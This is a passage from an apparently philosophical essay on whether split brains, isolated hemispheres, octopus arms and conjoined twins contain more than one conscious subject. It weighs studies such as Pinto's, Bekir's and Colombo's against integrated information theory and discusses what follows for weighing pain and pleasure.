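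Volz and colleagues put most weight on cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere produces a small behaviour that the other can detect, such as a slight movement of the eyes or face. In a 1971 experiment, a patient, LB, could correctly name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on the left, but took longer with larger digits. LB explained the delay as a silent count that stopped when one number "stood out".

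Hemispheres can also appear to share ideas when each is only adding to the same drawing. When a patient called JW saw "bow" and "arrow" on opposite sides, his left hand drew a bow and arrow. But when he saw "hot" and "dog", the same hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never the food. The right hemisphere presumably controlled the hand first and the left hemisphere afterwards. Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga also report in *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy* that one patient drew far more combined pictures when he could see what he was drawing.

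Pinto's group replied that cross-cueing should take time, and that patients were not significantly slower when they pointed to a stimulus with the "wrong" hand. Volz and colleagues answered that these patients had had many years to become quick at cross-cueing, and that Pinto's group had not reported reaction times for the spoken answers, which same-side control of the hand cannot explain.

Cross-cueing is a good explanation of how a patient could report a location or choose between two known options. It is less convincing for the identity of a picture, which would be much harder to signal, as Volz and colleagues accept. They also disagree with Pinto and colleagues about what the experiments found. They say the patient could not report identity across hemispheres, whereas Pinto and colleagues say both patients identified stimuli well above chance whichever way they answered.

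Volz and colleagues also cite evidence that the hemispheres work separately. When split-brain patients search for a target in an array, they are about twice as fast when the array is divided between the left and right visual fields as when it is all in one. Healthy people in the same experiment showed no such benefit. This is strong evidence that each hemisphere carries out its own search, but not that there are two conscious subjects. De Haan and colleagues point out that when healthy people follow several moving objects, each hemisphere tracks the ones on its own side without help from the other, yet one person seems to see them all.

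### The German patients

Few surgeons now perform callosotomies, and by 2017 most of the original patients had died. A hospital in Bielefeld, Germany, has since provided a new group of adult patients. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested four of them. Three (NR, TJ and LJ) had complete callosotomies. In the fourth, BT, the surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at its rear end, the splenium.

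In one test, the experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who had to indicate the same spot on the same hand or the matching spot on the other hand. In another, the patient felt an object and named it. In a third, the patient stared at the experimenter's nose and said how many fingers the experimenter was holding up to one side. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Test | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
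|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Touch, other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming, right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Naming, left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Fingers on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Fingers on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |

The three patients with complete callosotomies show the classic pattern. TJ's results are the clearest, because guessing among four fingers would have given about seven correct answers out of thirty in the touch test with the other hand. When the experimenter put an object in TJ's left hand, TJ insisted the hand was empty, although TJ could locate touches perfectly with it. TJ made only four of twelve gestures with the left hand when told to, but copied all nine that the experimenter demonstrated.

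Some of the other results are weaker. Bekir and colleagues count NR's three correct names out of five as a failure because five trials are too few to rule out guessing, but a patient who couldn't transfer any information would probably have done worse. The experimenters also stopped some tests early when patients became frustrated.

These tests differed from Pinto's, so the disagreement could have come from the methods. But at the 2026 symposium Michael Miller, who worked on the German study, reported that some of the patients had also done a computer version of Pinto's task with eye tracking. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract, there was no sign of a single system controlling responses across the hemispheres. The abstract gives no scores, so it is impossible to judge how clear the result was.

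The time between surgery and testing may explain much of the conflict. NR, LJ and TJ were tested 6, 26 and 34 months after their operations, while Pinto's patients, according to the magazine Discover, had theirs decades before testing. If people gradually learn to pass information between the hemispheres by cross-cueing or through deep connections, both results could be right for the patients tested, but neither would show what the operation does to everyone.

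### A centimetre of fibres

BT passed every test, which surprised the researchers. According to textbooks, different sections of the callosum carry different kinds of information, and the splenium carries vision. BT should therefore have been able to compare things seen on the two sides but not locate a touch on the opposite hand.

Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, used brain imaging to study the same group of patients. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, reports that four patients had complete callosotomies and two had partial ones, which left about 62 per cent of the callosum in one patient and about 10 per cent in BT. The researchers scanned the patients at rest and compared the results with scans of 100 healthy adults.

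In a healthy brain, activity in matching regions of the two hemispheres rises and falls together. After a complete cut, most of this coordination was gone, but it looked almost normal in both patients with partial cuts, including BT.

BT may not have been like this from the start. Researchers first tested BT 70 months after the operation, and Bekir and colleagues think the brain had probably reorganised by then. Earlier patients with only part of the splenium left could transfer visual information but little else when tested within six months of surgery. According to Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, Miller suspects that most of the reorganisation happens within a year, and the group has begun following patients over time to check. Bekir and colleagues also suggest that recovery may depend on a threshold amount of splenium remaining, because another patient, who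 may have had less left, did not recover as fully.

### When one mind would become two

*An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) applies IIT to this operation by modelling the hemispheres as two similar networks joined by "callosal" links. With the links intact, the model had one main complex. Cutting them left two, one in each hemisphere, and a much less integrated complex that contained both hemispheres and a deep structure feeding them. Tononi said that the hemispheres therefore still formed one entity in a sense. Under IIT's exclusion postulate, the larger complex would not be conscious, because it overlaps with two that are more integrated.

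At the 2026 symposium, Christof Koch said the theory implies that the score of the system spanning both hemispheres falls as the surgeon cuts. At some point, severing a few more fibres takes it below the score of one of the hemispheres, and at that moment one mind becomes two. If each hemisphere would score 10 by itself, for example, there is one subject while the joint system scores 10.01 and two when it scores 9.99, so the number of subjects jumps even though the score changes smoothly.

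Koch claims that the German patients support this prediction. Patients with complete cuts behave as if they had two minds, while BT behaves as if he had one. Koch finds it especially striking that the surviving fibres join the back of the cortex, because IIT's supporters locate the main complex there.

The evidence fits the theory but supports it much less than Koch suggests. Nobody observed a mind dividing, and there is no series of patients between BT and a complete cut. Nobody can calculate how many fibres the joint system needs to keep the higher score, so if BT had shown a full disconnection, Koch could have said that the threshold came earlier. The score depends on a system's weakest point, and the narrow bridge between the hemispheres is a natural place to look for it, so it was not obvious in advance that a tenth of the callosum would be enough.

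IIT is also not the only possible explanation for a threshold. Bekir and colleagues note that complex systems often show little change until they reach a critical point, so the hemispheres' ability to cooperate could collapse suddenly for reasons unrelated to the number of subjects. If BT's hemispheres were disconnected after the operation and BT recovered later, IIT would probably imply that two minds had merged into one over the following months.

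Behaviour can't reveal φs, as the coin-counting networks showed, and neither can correlated activity, because it may have a common cause. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, demonstrated this by showing a film to eight patients, six with complete cuts and two with partial ones. Activity in the two hemispheres became more closely correlated than at rest, and not only in sensory and motor areas. The film gave both hemispheres the same sights and sounds, so their activity could correlate without any communication between them. By contrast, *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, a 2024 imaging study, reports that some networks remain coordinated after a total cut, probably through deep connections.

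A better test would be to stimulate one hemisphere and measure how far the effect spreads into the other, since φs is about causes and effects. Another would be to study patients who had the opposite of BT's operation, with the back of the callosum cut and the front intact. We would expect two main complexes in these patients if IIT is right, but might expect one if global workspace theory is right, since it places much of the workspace in the frontal areas. Miller has asked whether patients could recover after such an operation, though not as a test of these theories.

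Even a perfect measurement of φs would not settle whether exclusion is true. Suppose that cutting a particular fibre makes the joint system's φs fall below that of the hemispheres. A supporter of IIT without exclusion would say that three overlapping subjects exist both before and after the cut, and that only their ranking has changed. The patient would behave the same way whether or not exclusion is true.

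### One subject, two, or no definite number

Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, describe Pinto's argument for a single subject as having two steps. The first infers a single agent from accurate responses with either hand, and the second infers a unified consciousness from a single agent. The second step is weaker, because two people playing a duet can act as one without having a unified consciousness.

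But the failure to compare shapes shows only a loss of access unity, so it does not establish two subjects either. Defenders of a single subject can say that the patient sees the two shapes together but can't use them together. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture. They note that on Lamme's recurrent processing theory, experiences can belong to one mind without being integrated, so cutting the callosum need not divide consciousness.

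The comparison with a film only partly helps, because someone watching such a film can notice the mismatch. A split-brain patient shown a square on the left and a circle on the right can't say whether they differ, which is hard to explain if one subject clearly sees both.

Elizabeth Schechter thinks there are two agents in a split-brain patient, and gives an analogy in The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*. Suppose you send several messages to an unknown address. If the replies show an understanding of all the messages together, one agent has probably read them all, though several agents might be sharing them. If each reply shows an understanding of only one message, different agents are probably answering. The hemispheres of a split brain are like the second case. A single forgetful reader could produce the same replies, but forgetting is a poor explanation when the messages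 arrive at the same time.

Consciousness in both hemispheres is the best explanation of the classic results, and Volz and colleagues add that the right hemisphere's abilities are too sophisticated to be unconscious. It can match pictures to words, remember them, and start a suitable action without the speaking hemisphere knowing why. Both hemispheres are therefore likely to have experiences, but how likely depends on the theory of consciousness. Functionalists have good reason to accept this conclusion, while people who tie consciousness closely to language do not.

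Another possibility is that the hemispheres share some experiences. Michael Lockwood suggested that consciousness might be only partly unified in this way, and de Haan and colleagues associate the idea with some of Schechter's work. Emotions are the most plausible candidates. Tononi noted in 2004 that both hemispheres seem to share emotional arousal after the operation, probably because deep structures send signals to both. So the patient might feel one fear while seeing a square, and the same fear while seeing a circle, without seeing the square and the circle together.

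On this view, phenomenal unity is not transitive, and subjects can't be bounded bundles of experiences. Anyone who wants to avoid these consequences can say there are two fears of the same kind. The same signals from deep structures would cause both, and no behavioural experiment could distinguish the two fears from one shared fear.

Thomas Nagel, whose 1971 article started much of the philosophical debate, rejected the proposals that a patient has one mind, two minds, or one mind that sometimes splits into two. He concluded that the ordinary idea of a single person does not apply to these patients, so they have no whole number of minds. De Haan and colleagues mention the possibility of one and a half first-person perspectives, but that is a different claim because it still gives a definite number. Nagel's view fits a gradual series of operations better than IIT does, because it does not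 require an exact point at which one mind would become two if a surgeon cut one fibre at a time.

De Haan and colleagues, who included people on both sides of the dispute, agreed in 2020 that the evidence was insufficient to decide whether consciousness divides. They suggested asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to indicate each choice by imagining something a scanner could detect in each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres chose independently and at random, they would agree on a quarter of the trials, and would agree ten times in a row about once in a million attempts. Consistent disagreement would be strong evidence against a single decision-maker, but agreement would be harder to interpret because shared habits or signals through the brain stem could also produce it.

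### Two minds before the cut?

Nagel's objection to the two-mind view is that if there are two minds after the operation, there may have been two before it. We could not rule out that everyone has two minds running in parallel so smoothly that nobody notices. Since other cuts could separate vision from speech within a hemisphere, we might also have to say that each hemisphere contains several minds, and Nagel asked, "Where is one to stop?" De Haan and colleagues report a similar worry, that the two-mind view presupposes two conscious hemispheres in every intact brain.

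Each hemisphere could be conscious after the cut without having been conscious before it. On integrated information theory (IIT), there is one mind before the cut and two after it, because the operation removes the more integrated system that had excluded the hemispheres from being conscious. Sider's maximal view could give the same answer, much as Aristotle held that a plant has one soul before it is divided and several after.

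IIT and the maximal view both reject the premise that duplicates are alike in consciousness. Anyone who accepts it can use the removal argument to conclude that there were two minds before the operation, as Blackmon does for patients who lose a hemisphere. But the argument requires an exact duplicate, and an ordinary callosotomy does not leave one. It stops the signals carried by some 200 million fibres, which immediately changes what each hemisphere does. To apply the argument strictly, we would have to imagine a device that fed each cut end exactly the signals it would otherwise have received.

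A patient with such a device would not show the classic pattern. The left hemisphere would still receive information about the left half of the visual field, so if it had experiences, they would probably cover much of what the whole person sees. Even if everyone has two conscious hemispheres, then, they don't normally have the narrow points of view that Sperry's tests seem to reveal, where one sees the key and the other the ring. In that case, the operation would have narrowed the experiences of two subjects that already existed. Before it, Nagel's two parallel minds would have had almost the same experiences, and if two minds can share an experience, they would perhaps have shared many of them.

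The iCog post accepts a conclusion that Nagel presented as absurd. It holds that both hemispheres are conscious and that the brain they make up is conscious too. The brain's consciousness comes from theirs and from the relations between them. On this view, cutting the corpus callosum weakens these relations, so the whole becomes less unified. The question of how many minds there are would then have several correct answers, like the question of whether a brain is one thing or eight lobes.

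This makes the number of subjects less mysterious, but it assumes that many small experiences can make up one mind, and split-brain patients don't show how that happens. It also need not lead to Nagel's endless series of smaller minds. A split-brain patient's right hemisphere can recognise objects, remember them and direct a hand to choose among them. A patch of cortex that only helps to produce speech does none of this by itself, so someone who thinks consciousness requires such abilities can accept that the hemispheres are conscious without accepting that the speech area is.

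## Isolated hemispheres, octopus arms and joined twins

After a callosotomy, both hemispheres still share a brain stem and a body, so it is hard to tell what either could do alone. It is easier to tell after two more drastic operations for severe epilepsy. In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove all or part of one hemisphere and disconnect whatever remains of it. In a hemispherotomy, they leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply but cut its connections to the other hemisphere and to the structures beneath it. After either operation, everything the patient says and does depends on the hemisphere that is still connected.

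Showing that a conscious brain has conscious parts would take evidence that a hemisphere is conscious while it is still working with the other one, not just after losing it. But the evidence about separated parts is usually much better. The same is true of an octopus's arms.

### Life with one hemisphere

*Resting-State Brain-Networks After Near-Complete Hemispherectomy in Adulthood* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a man who lost nearly all of his right hemisphere to a stroke at 39. Six years later he was fully alert and spoke fluently. He scored 26 out of 30 on a general test of cognition and 17 out of 18 on a test of planning and self-control. He could not see the left half of his visual field, his left side was weak, and he did badly at recognising incomplete pictures. But he had gone back to part-time work as a graphic designer.

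Cognitive ability varies more among surgical patients. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* reports an average IQ of about 94 for three adults who had lost the right hemisphere, compared with about 99 for four healthy adults. A woman who had lost the left hemisphere had similar scores. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026), by Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, lists IQ scores from 47 to 102, with a median of 77, for 22 people after hemispherotomy. Most of them had serious brain disease from early childhood, so the operation may not explain the low scores. *Hemihydranencephaly*, a paper on people who develop with only one hemisphere, cites a series of 71 children whose cognitive performance changed little after hemispherectomy.

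These differences matter to the patients, but they don't affect whether the patients are conscious. Someone with an IQ of 77 who talks about her day is conscious by any ordinary standard.

Doctors use the Wada test before surgery to find out which of a patient's hemispheres handles language and memory. *Roles of fMRI and Wada tests in the presurgical evaluation* describes how a doctor injects a fast-acting sedative into the artery that supplies one hemisphere. Electrical activity in that hemisphere slows, and the opposite side of the body goes limp. In *Wada test results contribute to the prediction of change in verbal learning*, patients then had to speak, follow instructions, name objects, read words and recognise pictures, and each hemisphere received a separate language score out of 29. The drug wears off within minutes.

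Blackmon cautions that the injection usually reaches only two of the hemisphere's three main arteries, so part of the hemisphere may stay awake. A patient whose speaking hemisphere is asleep may also say little or nothing. But Nagel thought it absurd to call someone who had lost the left hemisphere an automaton, since the person would still act intelligently, and most researchers would agree.

In all these cases, the working hemisphere is still supported by a brain stem and other deep structures. Someone could therefore argue that the brain stem is what is conscious and the hemisphere only supplies it with information. Blackmon replies that this would make all the planning and self-control that depend on the prefrontal cortex unconscious, which has little scientific support. The brain stem can also be thought of as many overlapping parts, so the objection would only move the problem to a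 smaller organ. Still, these cases show only that a hemisphere together with these deep structures is enough for consciousness.

### Was the surviving hemisphere conscious before?

Blackmon argues that it was. The argument starts from what it is like to lose a hemisphere:

1. Some patients experience being separated from a hemisphere.
2. This involves experiencing interaction with that hemisphere and later experiencing its absence.
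3. The experience of interacting with it depended only on the intrinsic physical properties of the part of the brain that survives.
4. So the surviving hemisphere, or some part of it, had experiences before the separation.

Patients do not have to notice the moment of separation. Blackmon compares this to losing a wallet, where it is enough to have had the wallet and then find it missing. The argument works for either hemisphere, so Blackmon concludes that an ordinary person has at least three minds, one for each hemisphere and one for the whole brain. We should not expect separate reports from the hemispheres, because anything one might report mixes with the other's activity before the person speaks.

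The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which is open to doubt. Blackmon defends it by claiming that anything containing some of the lost hemisphere cannot be what interacts with that hemisphere and then loses it. But when a woman loses a finger, the same woman had it before and misses it afterwards. Similarly, a patient could experience life with two hemispheres and then with one, without the surviving hemisphere ever having had an experience of its own.

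Blackmon answers that the argument is about one thing becoming detached from another, not about something losing one of its parts. But then an opponent can deny that any patient experiences detachment in this sense. The patient's memories don't settle the matter, since the surviving hemisphere could store a memory of an experience that only the whole brain had.

A connected hemisphere may also work differently from a solitary one. Fisher and colleagues found unusually strong links between all seven brain networks they examined in their patient's remaining hemisphere, on average two standard deviations stronger than in 20 healthy people. They had no scan from before the stroke, but they think the hemisphere reorganised as the patient recovered. If so, its abilities six years later are a poor guide to what it could do in an intact brain.

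The Wada test mostly avoids this difficulty, because a few minutes are too short for much rewiring. The removal argument would require the waking hemisphere to be an exact duplicate of what it was a moment earlier, and it is not, because the sedative cuts off signals from the other hemisphere. But anyone who thinks that connected hemispheres have no experiences of their own has to say that the waking hemisphere starts to have them when the sedative takes effect and stops when it wears off. Integrated information theory could give this result, because the two hemispheres would no longer form the most integrated system during sedation.

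Blackmon objects that persons would then come and go during the test. That seems too strong, because an opponent can say that one person is conscious throughout, first with two hemispheres and then with one. The opponent will find it harder to explain why a hemisphere should lose its own point of view just as it regains a source of information. For a functionalist, the Wada test is good evidence that each hemisphere is conscious even when connected to the other, since each can evidently understand and act by itself. The test will not persuade someone who thinks consciousness is a maximal property.

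### Cortex cut off inside the skull

The hemisphere that surgeons disconnect in a hemispherotomy is alive but cannot move the body or receive information about the world, except perhaps signals about smells in a few patients. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) call a stream of consciousness an "island of awareness" if sensory input does not shape it and it cannot be expressed in movement.

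Losing contact with the world does not by itself end consciousness. Dreamers have little contact with it, and the anaesthetic ketamine can block sensation and movement while leaving vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. Some patients with severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, become so paralysed that they appear brain-dead, and some of them later recall having been conscious. Unlike an isolated hemisphere, though, these people eventually regain contact and can describe what happened.

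Unlike a dreaming brain, an isolated hemisphere has also lost the signals from the brain stem and thalamus that help to keep the cortex active. Bayne and colleagues distinguish two roles that these signals could have. They might only trigger a state of the cortex that supports consciousness, as lightning can start a forest fire. Another trigger, such as electrical stimulation, might then make an isolated hemisphere conscious, just as a cigarette could start the fire. Or activity in the deep structures might itself be part of the physical basis of consciousness, in which case no isolated hemisphere could be conscious, however active it was.

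In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) studied the activity of such cortex in awake patients. They analysed electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, from ten children who were free of disabling seizures after surgery. Surgeons had isolated an entire hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. Each child had one recording from the year before the operation and another from 7 to 35 months after it. A neurologist removed the stretches with epileptic activity, leaving at least three minutes of quiet wakefulness per recording.

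The researchers measured the strength of slow waves (fewer than two cycles per second), which are typical of deep sleep. They also measured how steeply the strength of the signal falls from slow frequencies to fast ones. A steeper fall usually goes with a lower level of consciousness, and this steepness distinguishes waking from deep sleep and from several kinds of anaesthesia.

After surgery, slow waves became stronger in the isolated cortex of all ten children, and the fall in EEG power from low to high frequencies became steeper. Neither measure changed significantly on the connected side. Colombo and colleagues compared these results with recordings from 44 healthy children, awake and asleep. The connected side resembled the cortex of healthy children who were awake. The isolated side had values between those of the second stage of non-REM sleep and the third, which is the deepest. In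 nine of the ten children, the isolated side's value was outside the range of the healthy children while awake.

The children were therefore awake with one side of the brain while the other was in something like deep sleep, in some cases nearly three years after the operation. But the slow waves were smaller and longer than in normal sleep, and the isolated cortex had no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus.

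This is the best evidence so far that isolated hemispheres have little or no experience. Slow waves reflect moments when many cortical neurons fall silent together, which interrupts the complex exchanges that many researchers think consciousness needs. But people aren't always unconscious in deep sleep. In three studies, people woken from non-REM sleep reported dreams between 12 and 45 per cent of the time. Even in the deepest stage, a recent survey found reports of no experience in only about 70 per cent of cases. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious despite strong slow waves. Electrodes on the scalp could also miss a small region with wake-like activity. Colombo and colleagues claim only that the results are consistent with absent or reduced consciousness.

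The evidence from brain imaging is less clear. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) found reduced blood flow in the isolated hemispheres of two children, although networks of coordinated activity persisted. They interpreted this as a lower level of consciousness. Bauer and colleagues scanned 26 people and could analyse the isolated hemisphere in eight of them. The default-mode network, a set of regions that becomes more active when people daydream or remember, was still present in the isolated hemispheres, but the usual opposition between its activity and that of other regions was weaker. Activity in the isolated hemisphere was not significantly correlated with activity in the connected one.

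Bauer and colleagues regard this network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. It may not even be necessary, since Colombo and colleagues note that it can break down during psychedelic experiences, when consciousness is vivid. They also note that it can persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. A better test would be to send a magnetic pulse into the isolated cortex and measure how complex the response is, though Bayne and colleagues warn that stimulating a brain prone to epilepsy carries risks.

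If an isolated hemisphere were conscious, it would be natural to count a second subject in the patient's head, since nothing would unify its experiences with those of the other hemisphere. Bayne and colleagues leave open that one subject would instead have two streams of experience.

The slow waves are not evidence that a connected hemisphere lacks experiences of its own. Disease had damaged these hemispheres before the operation, and the operation removed the input that keeps cortex awake. A part could be conscious while connected and lose consciousness when cut off. This is the reverse of Sider's example, in which most of a house becomes a house only if the rest is missing. The slow waves also don't count against the removal argument, because the computer in that argument gives the copy in the vat every signal it would normally receive.

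### Octopus arms

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. Each arm has about 40 million, hundreds of times as many as a fruit fly's brain. The arms have sparse connections to the central brain and can do a good deal without it. They store the movement patterns for tasks such as fetching food. An amputated arm still grasps objects that touch its suckers, and when it is pricked with a pin, its skin flinches and it moves away.

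In a report for Rethink Priorities, an organisation that studies how to allocate resources between species, Joe Gottlieb considered whether each octopus arm might be a welfare subject, meaning a being for which things can go well or badly. He assumes that only beings with pleasant or unpleasant conscious experiences qualify. On that assumption, it is not enough for an arm to process information, or even to be conscious of something neutral.

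The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante has argued that each octopus arm is an independent cognitive system. Gottlieb accepts that there is some evidence for this, but only because Carls-Diamante counts the coordination of sensing and movement as a rudimentary form of cognition, which falls well short of experience. There is no evidence that an arm has a global workspace or represents its own states. Nor have arms shown any of the kinds of learning that some researchers treat as signs of consciousness, such as learning to connect two events separated by a gap. Octopuses may have some of these abilities, but it doesn't follow that their arms do.

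The best evidence that octopuses feel pain also suggests that the central brain is involved. In a 2021 experiment, Robyn Crook injected acid into octopuses, which then groomed the injured spot until they received a local anaesthetic. They also preferred the chamber where they had received the anaesthetic to the one where they had received the acid. Crook concluded that the central brain processes the signals from the injury. Gottlieb infers that the octopus may feel pain in an arm without the arm feeling it.

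An amputated octopus arm that pulls away from a pin can't be relying on the central brain, but withdrawal is weak evidence of pain. When a person's spinal cord is completely severed, their leg can still pull back from a stimulus they do not feel.

Gottlieb gives probabilities for two hypotheses:

- The Action-Relevant Hypothesis (0.025): octopuses normally house up to nine welfare subjects, so that any harm or benefit to one octopus has nine times the expected impact.
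- The Non-Action-Relevant Hypothesis (0.035): octopuses house, or split into, up to nine welfare subjects only in rare conditions, such as when all the arms have been amputated or when the brain is not controlling them.

The nine subjects in an octopus would be the central brain and the eight arms. For comparison, Gottlieb gives a probability of up to 0.1 that a split-brain patient contains more than one subject.

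These figures are one person's judgements, not calculated results. They also depend on assuming that there is one subject per animal unless strong evidence suggests otherwise. Someone who took the removal argument seriously would not assume this, but they would still lack evidence that arms feel anything, so a low probability is reasonable either way.

It is less clear how far apart the two figures should be. Amputation changes an octopus arm less than hemispherotomy changes a hemisphere, because an attached arm already receives little input from the brain. If an amputated arm were conscious, there would be a fairly strong case that a similar attached arm is too, at least when the brain isn't directing it. So the two figures should be close together, as they are, unless consciousness is maximal.

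Neither figure is about overlapping brains. Gottlieb asks whether an octopus contains nine separate centres of experience, not whether its central brain would still be a subject without one of its neurons. Someone could agree that the arms almost certainly feel nothing and still accept that the central brain contains millions of overlapping subjects.

### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins joined at the head. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind*, a 2011 New York Times article by Susan Dominus, reported that scans showed a thin line of tissue between their brains. Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, called it a thalamic bridge because it connects one twin's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays most sensory signals to the cortex. According to *Craniopagus*, an overview of twins joined at the head, their doctors decided that separating them would be too dangerous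 because of the risk of brain damage and circulation problems.

Nobody seriously doubts that the twins are two conscious people, with different tastes and each aware of the other. So two brains can have a direct neural link and both remain conscious. The twins would be an example of a conscious thing with conscious parts only if the joined pair of brains were also conscious. Integrated information theory implies that the pair isn't conscious, as long as it is less integrated than each brain. Without the theory's exclusion postulate, the pair would be conscious too.

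In the best-known story about them, Krista was eating ketchup when Tatiana tried to scrape the taste off her own tongue. This is how their family discovered that Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't. We would expect Tatiana's reaction if the bridge carries taste signals from one brain to the other.

The ketchup anecdote is striking, but it wasn't a controlled test. Tatiana's face is close to her sister's, so she could have smelled the ketchup or noticed Krista eating it. Mind Hacks' *best of both worlds* (2010) noted that nobody had formally tested shared perception in such twins, and warned that special abilities that parents report in their children often vanish in formal tests. It also named Lori and George Schappell as a famous earlier pair of twins with joined brains.

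An experimenter could easily test whether information passes between the twins by placing one of several flavours on Krista's tongue, hiding any sights or smells that might give it away, and asking Tatiana to identify it. If she could do so reliably, signals must be crossing the bridge, but this would not show whether the twins shared one token experience or each had a similar one of her own.

*A case of shared consciousness* (2020) concedes that practical experiments can't directly settle whether the twins share experiences. It argues that they probably do, because the brain processes particular contents in particular places. If Krista's brain alone does the processing that makes up the taste of ketchup, and the bridge gives Tatiana access to the result, it is natural to say there is one taste with two subjects.

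Alternatively, signals from Krista's tongue could cross the bridge and travel on to Tatiana's own cortex, so that each brain did its own processing. There would then be two tastes with a common cause, much as two televisions can show the same programme. Since the bridge joins the thalami, which relay signals towards the cortex, this account is at least as plausible. To choose between the two, we would need to know where the processing happens, and we can't learn that from the ketchup story.

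The twins' opposite reactions are also easier to explain if each has her own taste experience. If they share one, it must be neutral in itself, and Krista's pleasure and Tatiana's disgust must be separate experiences that accompany it. That is possible, since people can come to dislike a flavour that seems otherwise unchanged. But if the unpleasantness is part of how ketchup tastes to Tatiana, the twins do not share the whole experience. And if subjects are bounded bundles of experiences, as Mørch thinks, the twins could not share even a neutral taste.

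### Small parts and large parts

The hemisphere cases and the Hogan twins concern parts with billions of neurons and their own links to the senses and muscles, so they don't support the idea that small clusters of neurons are conscious. Blackmon extends the hemisphere argument to minor strokes and the natural death of cells, but the parts this adds are larger than a hemisphere, because a person who loses a few neurons keeps nearly all of the brain. Blackmon thinks it is reasonable to draw a line somewhere, and doubts that a single neuron has a mind that could experience being detached from the others.

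Octopus arms are relevant to whether smaller parts are conscious, because an arm has far fewer neurons than a human hemisphere. But an arm has its own skin, suckers and muscles, which a cluster of neurons in the cortex lacks. If the evidence that arms are conscious is weak, the case for a cluster of the same size is weaker still, unless being part of a more capable brain gives the cluster something the arm doesn't have.

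The most direct evidence about small pieces of cortex comes from animal experiments that Bayne and colleagues describe, in which researchers cut the connections between a slab of cortex and the rest of the brain. A slab of 10 by 6 millimetres was mostly quiet, with a burst of activity about every 10 to 30 seconds. A slab of 30 by 20 millimetres had a continuous slow rhythm like that of dreamless sleep. Smaller pieces of isolated cortex are thus even less like a waking brain than larger ones, and there is little reason to think they feel anything. But a patch of the same size in an intact, waking brain behaves differently because its neighbours constantly drive it, so we can't tell from the slabs whether that patch has experiences of its own.

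## How to count pleasure and pain if parts are conscious

Most people think that if two pains are equally bad, it is better to relieve both than only one. Jonathan Simon used this thought to argue against the idea that a person contains many conscious parts. His argument relies on a principle that Cutter quotes as Hedonic Beneficence. Under this principle, if we could equally relieve the pain of either a smaller or a larger number of experiencers, we ought to help the larger number, other things being equal.

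Suppose a doctor has one dose of painkiller and two patients with equally bad headaches. If the large-part claim is true, and every conscious part of a brain counts as a separate experiencer, the doctor should treat the patient whose brain has more conscious parts, which will be the one with more neurons. Segal describes a similar case about bodies. Unger's overlapping bodies differ in what they include at the edges, so a person with more surface area has more of them. If two people needed a kidney, we should then give it to the one with more surface area.

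### How much a few extra neurons would matter

For small k, a brain of n neurons has about nᵏ/k! parts that lack exactly k of them, so doubling n multiplies their number by about 2ᵏ. The table shows how many times as many of these parts a larger brain has.

| Neurons missing from the part | Brain with twice the neurons | Brain with 1 per cent more neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.01 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 1.1 |
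| 100 | about 10^30 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | about 21,000 |

Nobody would expect the loss of 1,000 scattered neurons out of 86 billion to make a person unconscious, so the bottom row is at least as relevant as the top one. A patient with 1 per cent more neurons than everyone else would then have a stronger claim to the painkiller than 20,000 other patients put together, and someone who lost 1 per cent of their neurons with age would lose almost all of their claim.

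Revising the number of subjects could change what we ought to do, though not in every case. If each person contained exactly two subjects, such as a brain and a whole human animal, relieving two people's pain would help four subjects instead of two, and would still be better than relieving one person's. But Cutter argues that the numbers don't always grow in proportion, as the table shows. Even when they do, the revision can matter, because many people believe in moral limits that give way only when enough is at stake. We may think that nobody has to undergo torture to save two strangers from it, but that someone might have to do so to save a million. If every stranger contains two subjects, about half a million strangers would be enough.

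Segal adds cases that involve only one person's choice. Someone thinking of bungee jumping would have to consider that millions of others would share the thrill, and that all of them would die if the rope broke. Someone thinking of donating a kidney would have to consider that millions of others would suffer during the recovery, though the operation might also save millions in the recipient.

In *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, Crummett (2022) calls a subject "non-agential" if it has morally significant experiences within an organism but is not responsible for at least some of what the organism voluntarily does. Crummett takes seriously the possibility that ordinary adults contain such subjects, and thinks their existence would affect many ethical questions. Punishment is an obvious example, since a prison sentence would also harm subjects who never chose to commit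 the crime.

### Whether a moral result can be evidence

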